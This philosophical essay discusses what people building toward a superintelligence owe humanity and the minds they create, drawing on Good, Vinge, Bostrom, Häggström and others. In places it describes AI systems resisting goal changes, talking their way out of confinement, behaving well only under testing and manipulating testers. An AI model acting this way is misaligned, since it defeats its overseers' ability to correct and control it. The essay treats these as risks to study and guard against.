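# The moral responsibilities of those who build toward the Singularity

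## The Singularity and its last step

The Singularity is the point at which technology creates an intelligence greater than any human's. After that point, nobody can predict events by ordinary extrapolation from the past. Most of the people who deliberately build toward the Singularity work on artificial intelligence (AI). Others favour radical enhancement, which means raising human abilities far beyond those any human has had.

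Every scientist has a duty to be honest, to take care of the people the work directly affects, and to follow the rules of research. Philosophers, AI researchers and the people trying to make greater-than-human minds disagree about whether those builders owe anything more. They also disagree about whether a heavier standard would cover all the work that leads to the Singularity, down to the design of a computer chip, or only the last step.

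### From an intelligence explosion to a movement

The idea goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities. So the machine could design a better machine than people can, that one could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this runaway an "intelligence explosion". The usual word for its product today is superintelligence: a mind that greatly outperforms the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. (Good asked for a little more, since his machine had to win at everything.)

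Good added that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later writers often quote the line without the proviso. Good was ambivalent about building such a machine. He opened his paper by claiming that human survival depends on building one early. A colleague had valued the economist John Maynard Keynes at 100,000 million pounds or more to the world, and Good thought an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times that, a "megakeynes", "although the sign is uncertain". He thought the human race might become redundant, and he asked whether the machine could feel pain and whether people should dismantle it once it was obsolete.

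The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the event its present name. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) credited the word to a remark by John von Neumann about ever-accelerating progress. But he thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind, whereas he himself considered greater-than-human intellect essential to the Singularity. He argued by analogy that prediction would fail. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection lets them, while humans can solve many problems thousands of times faster by running "what if" simulations in their heads. A mind that ran such simulations faster still would open the same kind of gap between itself and us. Vinge expected this to happen between 2005 and 2030. He did not share Good's hope that the machine would be docile, and thought it would no more be a tool of humans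 than humans are tools of rabbits.

Vinge listed four ways it might happen: superhuman computers, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human intellect. These fall roughly into two routes, AI and human enhancement. He counted networks and interfaces as enhancement and called them "intelligence amplification". He thought this was probably the easier route, and that most developers working on it did not recognise what they were doing.

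An intelligence explosion is not certain. Even if a machine is slightly better than its designers, each further improvement might be harder than the last. Vinge described a future in which computer hardware stops improving because nobody can automate the design work, and no machine ever wakes up.

The futurist Mark Plus coined the word "Singularitarian" in 1991, and for most of the 1990s it meant someone who believed in the concept of the Singularity. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2000), then a young AI theorist, reserved it for a person who thinks the creation of greater-than-human intelligence is desirable "and who works to that end". He also offered a scale on which helping when a chance comes along counts for 25%, looking for chances for 50%, and planning and creating them for 80%.

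The *Principles* already contain a rough ethics for builders. "Globalism" requires a Singularitarian to be willing to share whatever fate the Singularity brings to everyone else, so a person who wants godhood for herself alone does not qualify. "Independence" means that she needs no permission from other Singularitarians and that no organisation has any real moral force over her. "Nonsuppression" means that she does not try to stop other people's technology, even technology she fears. Yudkowsky backed this with the argument that someone will eventually create either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and that for humanity to survive, the superintelligence had better come first. He co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to hasten the event, but within eight months he had begun to worry that high intelligence would not bring benevolence.

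Yudkowsky conceded in the *Principles* that for many adherents, activism might amount to waiting for something to do. This is no longer true of the AI route. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of 'Potentially Catastrophic' Superintelligence Risks* reports that Microsoft has set up a superintelligence team and that Meta has renamed its AI research arm to stress the same aim. Booth (2026), in *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself*, describes a race between companies including OpenAI and Anthropic to automate AI research. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a November 2026 statement from OpenAI, the company's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman say it is imperative to keep building smarter AI and also propose limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people.

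The meaning of "singularity" has become less clear. Altman (2025) wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "the takeoff has started". In July 2026 he went further, judging by the ABC News headline *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). By December he was saying that the world was only "on the eve of the singularity", as Sanders (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*. We need a more precise definition to ask what builders owe at the decisive moment.

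### The last step and the earlier steps

The last step is the act that first creates a greater-than-human mind or releases it, after which people may be unable to undo the result. The earlier steps are the research and engineering that make this act possible but do not create such a mind.

Suppose an engineer designs a processor for video games that does many simple calculations at once. A university group then publishes a training method in which a neural network attempts a task, receives a score, and adjusts its internal settings towards whatever scored well. (Good had the same idea when he expected his machine to learn by "positive and negative reinforcement".) A company buys thousands of the processors, applies the method to a very large network, and gets a model that writes working software. Its staff hand the model more and more of their own job, first the code, then the experiments,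 then the choice of experiments. Then somebody starts a run in which the model designs and trains its own successor with no person deciding what comes next. The successor does the same, and after some rounds there is a mind that no human can match. Starting that run was the last step, and the engineer, the university group and nearly everyone at the company took earlier ones.

The middle steps of this chain already exist. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes how the company moved from writing code by hand, to using snippets from chatbots, to using agents that run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. By May 2026, its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase. In one experiment, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one.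 Anthropic measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours and designed every experiment themselves. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

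Anthropic uses the term "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system that can design and develop its successor entirely on its own. The company wrote that "we are not there yet" and that reaching this point is not inevitable. Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) explains that some companies use the term more loosely, for any feedback from AI into the making of better AI. In that sense, it has gone on for years, whenever people have used one generation of models to write code for the next. Self-improvement of this kind comes before the last step to the Singularity. Even the strict kind may not be the last step, because AI systems could start developing their successors on their own and then stop improving before they reach the human level.

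The definition also combines making the mind and releasing it, which could be separate acts. The engineer Eric Drexler argued that people could confine a superhuman machine, study its results and use them safely. If he was right, releasing the machine is a separate decision, perhaps made by different people. Vinge thought confinement was hopeless. He asked his readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. He judged that such a prisoner would sooner or later talk its way out, so in his view whoever makes the mind has in effect released it.

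Accounts also differ on how the last step would look to the people taking it. Altman told an interviewer, as quoted by Sanders, that his confidence that "we push the button on full RSI and nothing goes wrong" is not very high (RSI is recursive self-improvement). Anthropic also treats the step as a threshold. It wants laboratories, itself included, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models begin building their successors, according to *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). OpenAI's proposal seems more gradual, with safeguards due before each rise in capability, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). Vinge thought researchers might take the last step believing it was like the earlier ones, and be surprised by the result. He imagined them protesting afterwards that they had only been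 "tweaking some parameters".

Enhancement has its own series of steps toward the Singularity. In Vinge's version, they start with artificial limbs wired to nerves and low-speed brain links for stroke patients, and lead to high-bandwidth connections that would give a brain abilities no brain has had. The earlier steps are ordinary medicine, and many of the people who take them are not thinking about a Singularity.

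### Four senses of responsibility

"Responsible" has at least four meanings in these arguments, and people often shift from one to another. Suppose a dam bursts. A surveyor misread the rock forty years earlier, and his error is part of what *caused* the flood, even if nobody at the time could have read the rock better. The keeper on shift has a *duty in a role* to watch the gauges, whether or not anything goes wrong. If she slept through an alarm, she is also *blameworthy*, and people may fairly hold the flood against her. The board's seven members voted unanimously to put off repairs, so each of them *shares in what the group did*, although the motion would have passed without any one member's vote. Philosophers call this complicity when what the group did was wrong and the member took part knowingly.

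A builder can have some of the four without the others, as in the dam example. The chip engineer helped cause whatever the company's model becomes, but she had no role in the company and probably did nothing blameworthy. A safety officer who joined last month has caused very little but has heavy duties. Vinge's surprised researchers certainly caused the event, but whether they can be blamed depends on whether they should have foreseen it. A programmer whom the company could replace tomorrow makes almost no difference alone but still belongs to the group that caused the outcome.

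Most of the dispute about a heavier standard concerns duty. To claim that builders owe more than other scientists is to claim that they have a special obligation, a duty that falls on someone because of their role or actions and not on everyone alike. Blame matters less here than in most of ethics because it comes after the event, and Vinge counted human extinction among the possible outcomes, which would leave no one to assign blame. He also thought that no one could prevent the Singularity, since rivals would always press on. Yet he wrote that "we are the initiators", with some freedom to set the conditions under which it starts. Builders are therefore answerable for how the Singularity happens, even if no one can prevent it.

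Yudkowsky gave an example in which Alice has money, Bob has a plan and Carol has the skill to carry it out. Alice pays Bob, and Bob hires Carol to write an AI. Yudkowsky denied that Alice is Bob's patron or that Carol is really an employee, because each is pursuing a personal goal and using the others to reach it. He was writing about gratitude and obedience, not blame, but the same reasoning seems to take away Carol's best excuse, that she was only an employee.

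### Two readings of the question

The question of whether a heavy responsibility belongs to the last step alone has two possible meanings. One concerns burden, whether the people who take the last step carry the responsibility alone or share it with those who took the earlier steps. The other concerns permission, whether only people who accept that responsibility may take the last step. Answering one question does not settle the other. Someone could hold that the chip engineer shares the burden and also that no company, however conscientious, may start the final run on its own authority.

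On the burden, people have taken these positions:

- All builders owe more than other scientists, at whatever stage they work, because of what they are trying to make and the risk they lay on people who never agreed to it.
- The heavier standard applies to the last step alone, a view with a precedent in the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's warning about the final step and an echo in OpenAI's plea of 2023, which The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* quotes, not to apply similar standards to technology "far below this bar".
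- Responsibility spreads back along the chain to those who made the earlier steps, more heavily to those who knew where the work was going.
- The ordinary standard of science is enough for everybody, the last step included.
- The weightiest duty is to build, and soon, because delay costs lives; Good's opening sentence points this way, and so does Yudkowsky's reminder that 150,000 people die every day.

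On permission, the answers run from very loose to very strict:

- Anyone who is able to take the last step may do so without asking.
- Only those who have accepted responsibility for the outcome beforehand, and have shown that they can bear it, may take it.
- Acceptance is not enough without a public mandate, meaning permission given through a process that those affected can accept as legitimate; OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, also from 2023, called for strong public oversight of the most powerful systems and admitted that the company did not yet know how to design the mechanism.
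- Nobody may take it as things stand, a conclusion close to that of the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who told the reporters whose story Fortune carried that fully autonomous self-improvement is "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity".

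## Why builders might owe more than other scientists

People who think that all builders owe more than other scientists, whatever stage they work at, rely on five claims:

- If the work goes badly, it could harm or kill everyone.
- People may be unable to undo the result.
- Builders know about the danger, and many of them talk about it openly.
- They are making a superintelligence on purpose, and they could do something else.
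- They choose what the new mind will want and, if it has feelings, what it will feel.

Each of these claims is also true of people we hold to the ordinary standard. An astronomer who tracks asteroids knows about a danger to everyone, a surgeon does things that nobody can undo, and a dog breeder chooses an animal's temperament. Nobody asks any of them to prove, before starting work, that humanity will survive it. So it matters which of the claims creates the special obligation, and whether it can do so alone.

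### High stakes and no second chance

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early account of what sets this work apart in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), where he argued that superintelligence is "not just another technology". Most inventions give people one new ability, but a superintelligence would do research itself and so speed up every other technology, including advanced weapons as well as cures for ageing and disease. It could design better versions of itself, as Good had argued. Because it would be software, a second copy would cost almost nothing. It could also make its own plans. And it might arrive suddenly, since Bostrom thought reaching human-level AI would probably take much longer than getting from there to superintelligence, which might take only days.

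Bostrom also explained why the result might be permanent. A system with a definite top goal judges every option by how well it serves that goal, including the option of changing the goal. Since a change would nearly always serve the present goal badly, the system keeps its goal and resists anyone who tries to change it. If it also plans better than they do and has technologies they lack, they will probably fail. This is good news if the designers gave it a kind goal, because a machine that cares about people will want to go on caring about them, but if the designers chose the wrong goal, people are stuck with it. Bostrom's example is a machine that wants to make as many paperclips as possible and turns the Earth into paperclip factories.

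The argument depends on the machine having a clearly identified top goal, as Bostrom recommended. Modern systems may not have one. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then working on safety at OpenAI, suggested in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023) that future AIs could have partial or malleable goals, as most people do. Such a machine might be easier to correct, but it might also drift away from a good goal its makers gave it.

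Even if Bostrom is right about the stakes, high stakes alone do not create a special obligation. The mathematician Olle Häggström makes the fullest recent version of the case against the builders in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025). He points out that anyone who crosses a street has a tiny chance of starting a global catastrophe. A wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped start a world war. Pedestrians are not obliged to conduct a safety review, because the probability is negligible. The size of a possible harm matters only once its probability is large enough to take seriously.

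When harm is irreversible, so that nobody can compensate the victims or try again, builders have to meet whatever duties they have before it occurs. Societies usually let people take risks and make them pay for the damage afterwards. In a footnote to a 2000 essay in Wired, Bill Joy, then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, quoted David Forrest's analysis of what would happen if the law treated nanotechnology this way. No developer could ever cover the cost of destroying the biosphere, so the threat of paying for it could not make the work safe.

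The philosopher Hans Jonas thought that risks of this kind called for a new ethics. His *Technology and Responsibility* argues that all earlier ethics took the human condition as fixed and the reach of human action as narrow, and that modern technology has made both assumptions false. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, Jonas argued that when so much is at stake, bad forecasts should take priority over good ones. He accepted that every action is partly a bet and that people sometimes have to bet with things that belong to others, but he held that nobody may stake the existence of humanity. He thought people could live without the greatest good but not with the greatest evil. He therefore allowed that a leader might risk a whole nation to save it from destruction, but he rejected total risks for the sake of a better future.

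Under this rule, promising an end to disease does not justify the bet. A builder who says that somebody worse would otherwise get there first has a better defence, and the leading companies have tended to use it. In Häggström's account, OpenAI grew partly out of distrust of Google's laboratory DeepMind, and Anthropic and xAI out of distrust of OpenAI. Bostrom argued similarly in 2003. He expected that people would one day have to take the gamble of superintelligence anyway, and that it could protect them from other dangers, such as war with nanotechnology. So he judged that the overall risk would be smallest if they built it "with great care, as soon as possible". If humanity is in danger whether or not anyone builds, Jonas's rule seems to forbid both building and not building. Then we have to compare the two risks, which is the kind of calculation he wanted to rule out.

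### Knowing and choosing

The leaders of the AI companies cannot claim they were unaware of the risk, because they have described it themselves in statements that Häggström collects. Altman repeatedly spoke in 2023 of "lights out for all of us" as the worst case. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the risk at 10 to 25 percent. Both signed a 2023 public statement on the risk of extinction from AI, as did Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind.

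Knowing about a danger makes people easier to blame, but it is an odd source for the obligation itself. Anyone who reads the news now knows roughly what Altman knows about the worst case, yet newspaper readers do not owe the world a safety review. And if only those who know about the danger have the duty, a builder could escape it by not looking. Jonas's answer was that people have a duty to seek knowledge that matches the power of their actions. On this view, a builder who has not studied the risk has already failed in that duty and cannot use ignorance as an excuse.

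Joy came to the question through his own work, having spent his career trying to make software reliable. Then he came to believe that computers might reach human-level power by about 2030, and that he might be making tools for "the technology that may replace our species". He said this made him very uncomfortable, partly because people so often overestimate their ability to design things. His Wired essay covers robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology, and all three worried him because their products could copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, a self-copying machine or organism can go on spreading after its makers have lost control.

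Joy felt more responsible for the work he might still do than for the work he had already done. If he came to believe that more reliable software made the world more dangerous, he would be "morally obligated to stop this work". He also thought that builders in 2000 had less excuse than the physicists of the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme. The physicists were at war and feared that Hitler would get the bomb first. The new builders faced no such enemy and were driven by habit, money and "our competitive need to know".

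Builders' responsibility depends partly on their work being voluntary. No builder intends a catastrophe, just as no drunk driver intends a crash, but builders do intend the project that carries the risk, and they could refuse it. This separates them from people who merely live in a dangerous world. Choosing the work is not enough on its own to create this responsibility, since composers also choose to write symphonies.

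These points describe a person who knowingly and by choice exposes everyone else to a serious risk of irreparable harm. An act can create duties beyond the general duty not to endanger others, which is a reply to a sceptic who says that builders have only that general duty, with more people at risk. For example, nobody may push people into a hole in the road, but the person who dug it must also put up a fence and a lamp, which a passer-by need not do. The case against the builders is that they are creating a greater danger than anyone has before, so they have a duty to protect people from it.

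### The taxi at the bridge

Häggström starts with a smaller risk. You are in the back of a taxi with your two closest relatives. The bridge ahead has begun to open for a ship, and the driver asks whether to try jumping the gap. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills all four of you, so of course you say no.

Häggström then compares the driver with Altman, who in August 2025 was deciding whether to release the model GPT-5. Both hope for something good and risk something far worse. He thinks three differences give Altman more reason for restraint than the driver has. The taxi's risk is a known 1%, while nobody has a reliable figure for a new AI model. Eight billion lives are at stake in the AI case, compared with four lives in the taxi. And the driver, unlike Altman, asks his passengers for permission.

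Häggström concedes, however, that GPT-5 might do vastly more good than saving five minutes, and somebody who expects it to help cure diseases will not see her choice as similar to the taxi driver's. The thought experiment works best against a builder who takes a real chance of extinction for an ordinary commercial gain. It is weaker against one who thinks the gain is enormous, or that the chance is closer to one in a billion than one in a hundred.

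OpenAI released GPT-5 the day after the date on Häggström's paper, and no catastrophe followed. This does not refute him. A driver who jumps the bridge at a 1% risk gets across 99 times out of 100, so a safe crossing does not show that his passengers were wrong to worry.

Nobody can insist on zero risk. Häggström would accept a probability of 10⁻³⁰ without complaint, so the acceptable limit must be somewhere above that. A one-in-a-million risk to eight billion people means 8,000 expected deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product. Including future people, using Bostrom's conservative estimate of 10¹⁶, raises the expected toll to 10 billion. But Häggström does not treat either figure as decisive. Decision theorists have long argued about multiplying a tiny probability by an immense loss, since this can make almost any remote possibility outweigh everything else.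 He also thinks there is no need to bring in the distant future when the people at risk include his readers and their families.

Häggström turns to the "Faust parameter", a number that each person has to choose for herself. Aaronson proposed it in a blog post, *Should GPT exist?*, and named it after the scholar who sold his soul for knowledge. Häggström defines it as the highest probability of extinction at which you would still not want to halt AI development, and gives Aaronson's as 2%. Aaronson defined it slightly differently, as the chance of existential catastrophe that he would accept "in exchange for learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions", and said it "might be as high as" 0.02.

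Some readers mistook the 2% risk that Aaronson would tolerate for his estimate of the actual risk, so he gave that estimate as well. He put the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction at around 2% too, and the chance that it would play a central part in *saving* humanity at about the same or higher. He has grown more worried since then. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a later post on the book of that title by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, he conceded that they had seen further ahead than he had, and that he ought at least to update his views.

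Häggström says only that his own Faust parameter is far above 10⁻³⁰ and far below the present risk, which he judges to be at least 10%. He warns that if a company treats a 2% risk as acceptable for GPT-5, the same risk is presumably acceptable for GPT-6, GPT-7, and every new model from every competitor, and the risks accumulate.

If each release carries a 2% chance of extinction, humanity survives *n* releases with probability 0.98ⁿ. Extinction first becomes more likely than survival after 35 releases, when the chance of survival is 49.3%. After 100 releases, it is about 13%. To keep the total risk at 2% over 35 releases, each release could carry a risk of only about 0.058%, or one in 1,700.

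This sum assumes the releases are independent, so the next one still has a 2% risk even after we survive the first 34. Real releases share things like training methods and safety techniques. Suppose the only uncertainty is whether a shared method is sound, there is a 2% chance it is not, and an unsound method would kill everyone at the first release. Then the total risk from all 35 releases is 2%, the same as from the first alone. The true figure could lie between these two figures. But it could also be higher than the independent sum, because models become more capable, and the good behaviour of a system too weak to take over the world is poor evidence of how a system that could do so would behave.

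A builder who checks only that each release is below some limit has not done enough. She has to consider the whole series of releases, many of which come from her competitors.

### The atmospheric ignition study

Scientists faced a question like this during the Manhattan Project, when the physicist Edward Teller worried that an atomic explosion might set fire to the air. Enough heat can make light atomic nuclei fuse and give off energy. If nitrogen nuclei in the air fused and produced more energy than the hot air lost, the reaction would spread around the planet. The physicist Arthur Compton thought that even Nazi rule would be better than "the chance of drawing the final curtain on mankind", according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

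In a report on whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller chose the most dangerous value wherever they were unsure of a number. They assumed, for example, that nitrogen nuclei would react far more readily than anyone had reason to think. Then they compared the energy the reactions would produce with the energy that would escape as radiation. The losses were always greater, so the fire would go out. They still ended the report by calling further work "highly desirable", because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory basis in experiment.

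Häggström uses this last sentence to show that the project carried out the first test, in July 1945, before the question was settled. The dates do not quite fit, because the report is from August 1946, more than a year after the test. The physicists had certainly looked at the problem during the war, but it is not clear that they used the same reasoning. Joy writes that a revised calculation before the test had reduced the danger to "a three-in-a-million chance". The 1946 report contains no such probability, only the comparison of energies. Later calculations ruled out ignition altogether.

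The case still supports part of the argument for a special obligation. Many physicists in the 1940s could have worked out whether the air would burn, but the people about to set off the bomb had to. They took on the burden of showing that it would not, and did so by deliberately overestimating the danger at every step. However, the people who judged the risk also wanted the test, and nobody else was in a position to check them.

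Häggström finds similar wording in the technical report that OpenAI published with GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI wrote that the model was "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources on its own, and that fully characterising the risks needed further research. But OpenAI's evidence was much weaker. The physicists were dealing with well-understood forces and could calculate a worst case, whereas OpenAI had tests of how the model behaved. Häggström explains that such tests cannot provide the same assurance because they never cover every situation the model will meet, a clever enough model could behave well only while people are testing it, and staff have to run the model to test it, which is itself a risk if it can manipulate them.

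### What builders owe the mind they make

Builders may owe something to the new mind as well as to the rest of humanity, and one of the five claims may be enough to establish this second duty. If you make a being that can suffer, and you choose what it suffers from, you seem to owe it something even if it threatens nobody.

Yudkowsky was already working on how to make AI benevolent when he discussed this in a December 2005 lecture. The published version, *Creating a New Intelligent Species* (2006), compares the designer of an AI with a parent. Parents choose how to raise a child, but natural selection has already settled what the child can become and made a hug from a loved one feel good. An AI's designer has to choose those things too, so Yudkowsky holds the designer responsible for "both nature and nurture".

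Creating minds makes new kinds of wrong possible. A programmer could create a mind that feels a loving hug as pain. He would not have injured it in the usual sense, because it was never healthy. Yudkowsky called this "designing, and then creating a broken soul". He also thought that copying human nature would be a failure of care. Lottery winners are delighted for a while and then return to roughly their old level of happiness, and he asked whether anyone designing a mind from scratch should build that in. He said that evolution had left a good deal of darkness in human beings, and that people who make new minds owe them something better.

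Yudkowsky's practical advice was to avoid making an AI that is a person. He listed three warning signs: an AI that starts talking about the mystery of its own consciousness, one that wants recognition as a person and resents exclusion, and one that combines pleasure and pain with a rich model of itself. He argued that nobody should build such an AI unless they are willing to take on "the full burden of responsibility" for a species and for a life worth living. He hoped that a powerful intelligence could exist without being a person, much as natural selection produces complex designs without being one.

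The philosophers Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) similarly argue, in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, that if an AI is like a human being in every way that matters morally, we owe it what we owe any human stranger. If we also made it, they argue, we probably owe it more, as a parent does to a child or a god to a creature. Schwitzgebel explained why in a passage quoted in MIT Technology Review's *Our Robotic Children* (2015), saying that makers of conscious robots would be "substantially responsible for their welfare".

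Other views are less generous. In *Our Moral Duties to Artificial Intelligences* (2015), Schwitzgebel considered the idea that a maker owes only a life that is better, on the whole, than not existing. He noted that a sadistic teenage god in one of his own stories reasons roughly this way. That standard seems too low, since it would excuse a great deal of deliberate cruelty as long as the victim was still glad to be alive. In *Transhuman Parenthood*, Sethe (2006) proposed that the created being should also owe something to its maker. A being made for a purpose would serve that purpose while it matured, if the work did not distress it or harm its development, and would become a full citizen once it had agreed to repay the cost of its creation, which human parents do not usually ask of their children.

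Another response is that we should never get into this position. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson argues that people should not make machines to which they would owe anything, because such machines would take resources from those who already need them and might lead us to treat real people worse. Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, replies that this does not help if companies go ahead anyway. Klotz also reports a stricter proposal by the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who wants a worldwide moratorium until 2050 on research that risks creating artificial consciousness, since it could vastly increase suffering. Bryson and Metzinger both think builders have a special obligation even before any artificial mind exists, which is not to make one.

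These duties to the machine fall on a different group of builders from the duties about extinction. Somebody who made a feeling machine no cleverer than a dog would owe it care, even though it could never bring about the Singularity. A company that built a superintelligence with no inner life would owe it nothing, but would still owe a great deal to everybody else. If a superintelligence did have feelings, the two kinds of duty could conflict, because being ready to stop might mean switching off a person, and testing a mind for safety might mean deceiving it.

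### What the heavier standard would require

Supporters of the heavier standard would add several duties to those that every scientist already has:

- *Proof of safety beforehand.* Häggström says developers should "convincingly demonstrate, prior to deployment, that the risk is small". An ordinary chemist has to handle her materials safely, but nobody expects her to show that chemistry will not end the world.
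- *Disclosure.* Joy wanted scientists and engineers to adopt a strong code of conduct, like the Hippocratic oath that doctors take, and to blow the whistle "even at high personal cost". He thought others could verify that dangerous work had stopped only if companies gave up some of their secrecy.
- *Readiness to stop.* Joy backed the call by Hans Bethe, a senior physicist of the Manhattan Project, for scientists to cease work on weapons of mass destruction. He extended it to the new technologies and used the word "relinquishment". His model was the American decision to give up biological weapons without waiting for anyone else.
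- *Benefit for everyone.* Bostrom thought at least all humans, and probably many other sentient creatures, should get a significant share of what a superintelligence could provide. He named its makers' own interests as a temptation to guard against.

Readiness to stop is probably the hardest of these to combine with running a company. A company can publish its test results and still sell its product, but it cannot easily promise investors a superintelligence while telling the public that it may never build one.

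### Speculative risks and the burden of proof

The obvious objection is that nobody knows how large the risk is. The figures in this debate run from Aaronson's 2% to Amodei's 25%, and no one can derive any of them. Aaronson admitted that any justification for his would rest on other subjective guesses, "terminating at made-up numbers". He found it entirely plausible that AI would remain a set of tools no more able to plot against us than a search engine. The objector argues that if the probability can be almost anything, so can the obligation. Anybody could then halt any research by imagining a bad enough result, and that test would have ruled out many useful inventions.

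The usual reply is that the burden of proof belongs to the builder. Klotz bases this on the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to delay precautions against serious or irreversible harm. He reads the principle as a rule about who bears the burden of proof and denies that it amounts to a ban. The physicist Percy Bridgman took a similar view in 1946, when the United States was preparing to set off an atomic bomb under water. He admitted that he was no nuclear physicist, but wrote that to an outsider the case for running even a slight risk of catastrophe looked "exceedingly weak".

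I think this reply is right about who should do the work. The builder chose to create the risk, has the best access to the evidence and expects to profit, and none of this is true of the people she exposes to it. If a taxi driver says nobody knows the odds of clearing the gap, his passengers have more reason to get out.

But Klotz's rule does not specify how strong the proof must be. If builders have to show that the risk is below one in a million, present methods cannot show this for any very capable model, and the rule becomes a ban. Häggström accepts this result and says the companies should stop. Someone also has to decide which dangers are plausible enough to need an answer, or builders would have to refute every imagined danger. The leading AI companies have made that decision easier, since someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent cannot also dismiss it as speculation.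 A builder who sincerely believes the danger is negligible has more room to object, although she would still have to explain why so many of her colleagues are wrong.

Bostrom's argument for building soon raises a harder problem. If delay is also a risk, those who want to stop the work must justify their position too. They could answer that people can usually end a delay that proves mistaken, whereas a superintelligence with the wrong goal may leave no one able to correct anything. This is a good reason to ask more of builders than of their critics, but it is strongest when the work becomes irreversible.

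## A stricter standard for the last step alone

Perhaps the stricter standard should apply only to the step that makes the work irreversible, if that is where the case for asking more of builders is strongest. On this view, the people who start the run that produces a superintelligence must show beforehand that it is safe, while everyone who took an earlier step has only the ordinary duties of a scientist. An engineer who designed a video-game processor, for example, has to report its performance honestly and follow the factory's safety rules, but she does not have to consider what somebody might train on it twenty years later.

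### Minsky's "final step"

*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) quotes an early warning from Marvin Minsky's afterword to *True Names*, a science-fiction story by Vinge. Minsky wrote that the "ultimate risk" comes when people "attempt to take that final step" and design programs that make themselves more and more powerful.

The longer text, Minsky's *"Society of Mind" version of epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel, "True Names"* (1984), puts the warning after a fairly cheerful forecast. Minsky expected that people would stop writing programs line by line and instead express what they wanted in words, gestures or examples, leaving large programs to work out how to do it. He saw three risks in this. First, a program that chooses the means may misinterpret the goal, and its user may notice too late, as in the tale of the Sorcerer's Apprentice. Second, people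 deceive themselves about what they want, so they may ask for the wrong thing. Third, "greedy, lazy, master-minds" would be tempted to build programs that improve themselves, partly to gain power and partly to avoid working out their own desires. With machines that strong, "the slightest accident of careless design" could lead them to put their goals ahead of ours.

Only the third risk is specific to the last step. Anyone who hands a job to an AI agent today already runs the other two. Minsky took those two seriously, but he still looked forward to the programs that would pose them, and he reserved the word "ultimate" for programs that improve themselves. In September 2026, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio joined scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic in similarly warning that automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion. They want governments to act, as Stan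 (2026) reported in *The window for action may close*.

A thought experiment by Muehlhauser and Helm illustrates why carelessness matters so much more at this step. They imagine an all-powerful genie who will return in fifty years and demand a set of moral principles, which it will then enforce throughout the universe for ever, with great precision and no common sense. If you tell it to minimise human suffering, it may painlessly kill everyone, since dead people do not suffer. If you ask it instead to satisfy human desires, it may rewire our brains so that we want only to lie on the ground.

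A chatbot with either of these goals would be a nuisance, and its makers would retrain it. The same mistake becomes fatal when the machine is powerful enough to achieve its goal and nobody can correct it afterwards. This is the best reason for treating the last step differently from the steps before it.

Muehlhauser and Helm conclude that designers must give the machine the right goals before it improves itself beyond their control. Human values are so complex that nobody knows how to write them down, so whoever means to take the last step must start preparing long before. A defender of the last-step view can accept this as a condition for taking the step. A surgeon needs years of training before her first operation, but not everyone who has studied anatomy has a surgeon's duties. Likewise, the need for early preparation does not extend the stricter standard to everyone whose earlier work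 contributed to the last step.

### Earlier work as ordinary science

The first argument for leaving earlier work alone is that the worst harm cannot happen unless somebody takes the last step. AI that falls short of superintelligence can still do great damage. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, lists unstable economies, new biological weapons and police states with perfect surveillance. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the later name of Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, and few people want stricter limits on AI than they do. Yet they think humanity could probably survive all the harms on that list, and they most fear systems that could take control permanently. The lesser harms resemble those that other technologies cause, and societies have laws and professional rules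 for dealing with them.

Most of the earlier work would also be worth doing even if nobody ever took the last step of building a superintelligence. A training method can help doctors read scans, and a brain link can let a paralysed person type.

A standard that covered everything superintelligence needs would also cover people who could not have foreseen how their work would be used. In the middle of the nineteenth century, George Boole worked out an algebra for reasoning about true and false statements. He could not have guessed that every digital computer would depend on it. The standard would cover him, along with much of statistics, electrical engineering and the study of the brain. Under such a standard, most of science would be wrong to do, though scientists would more likely ignore it.

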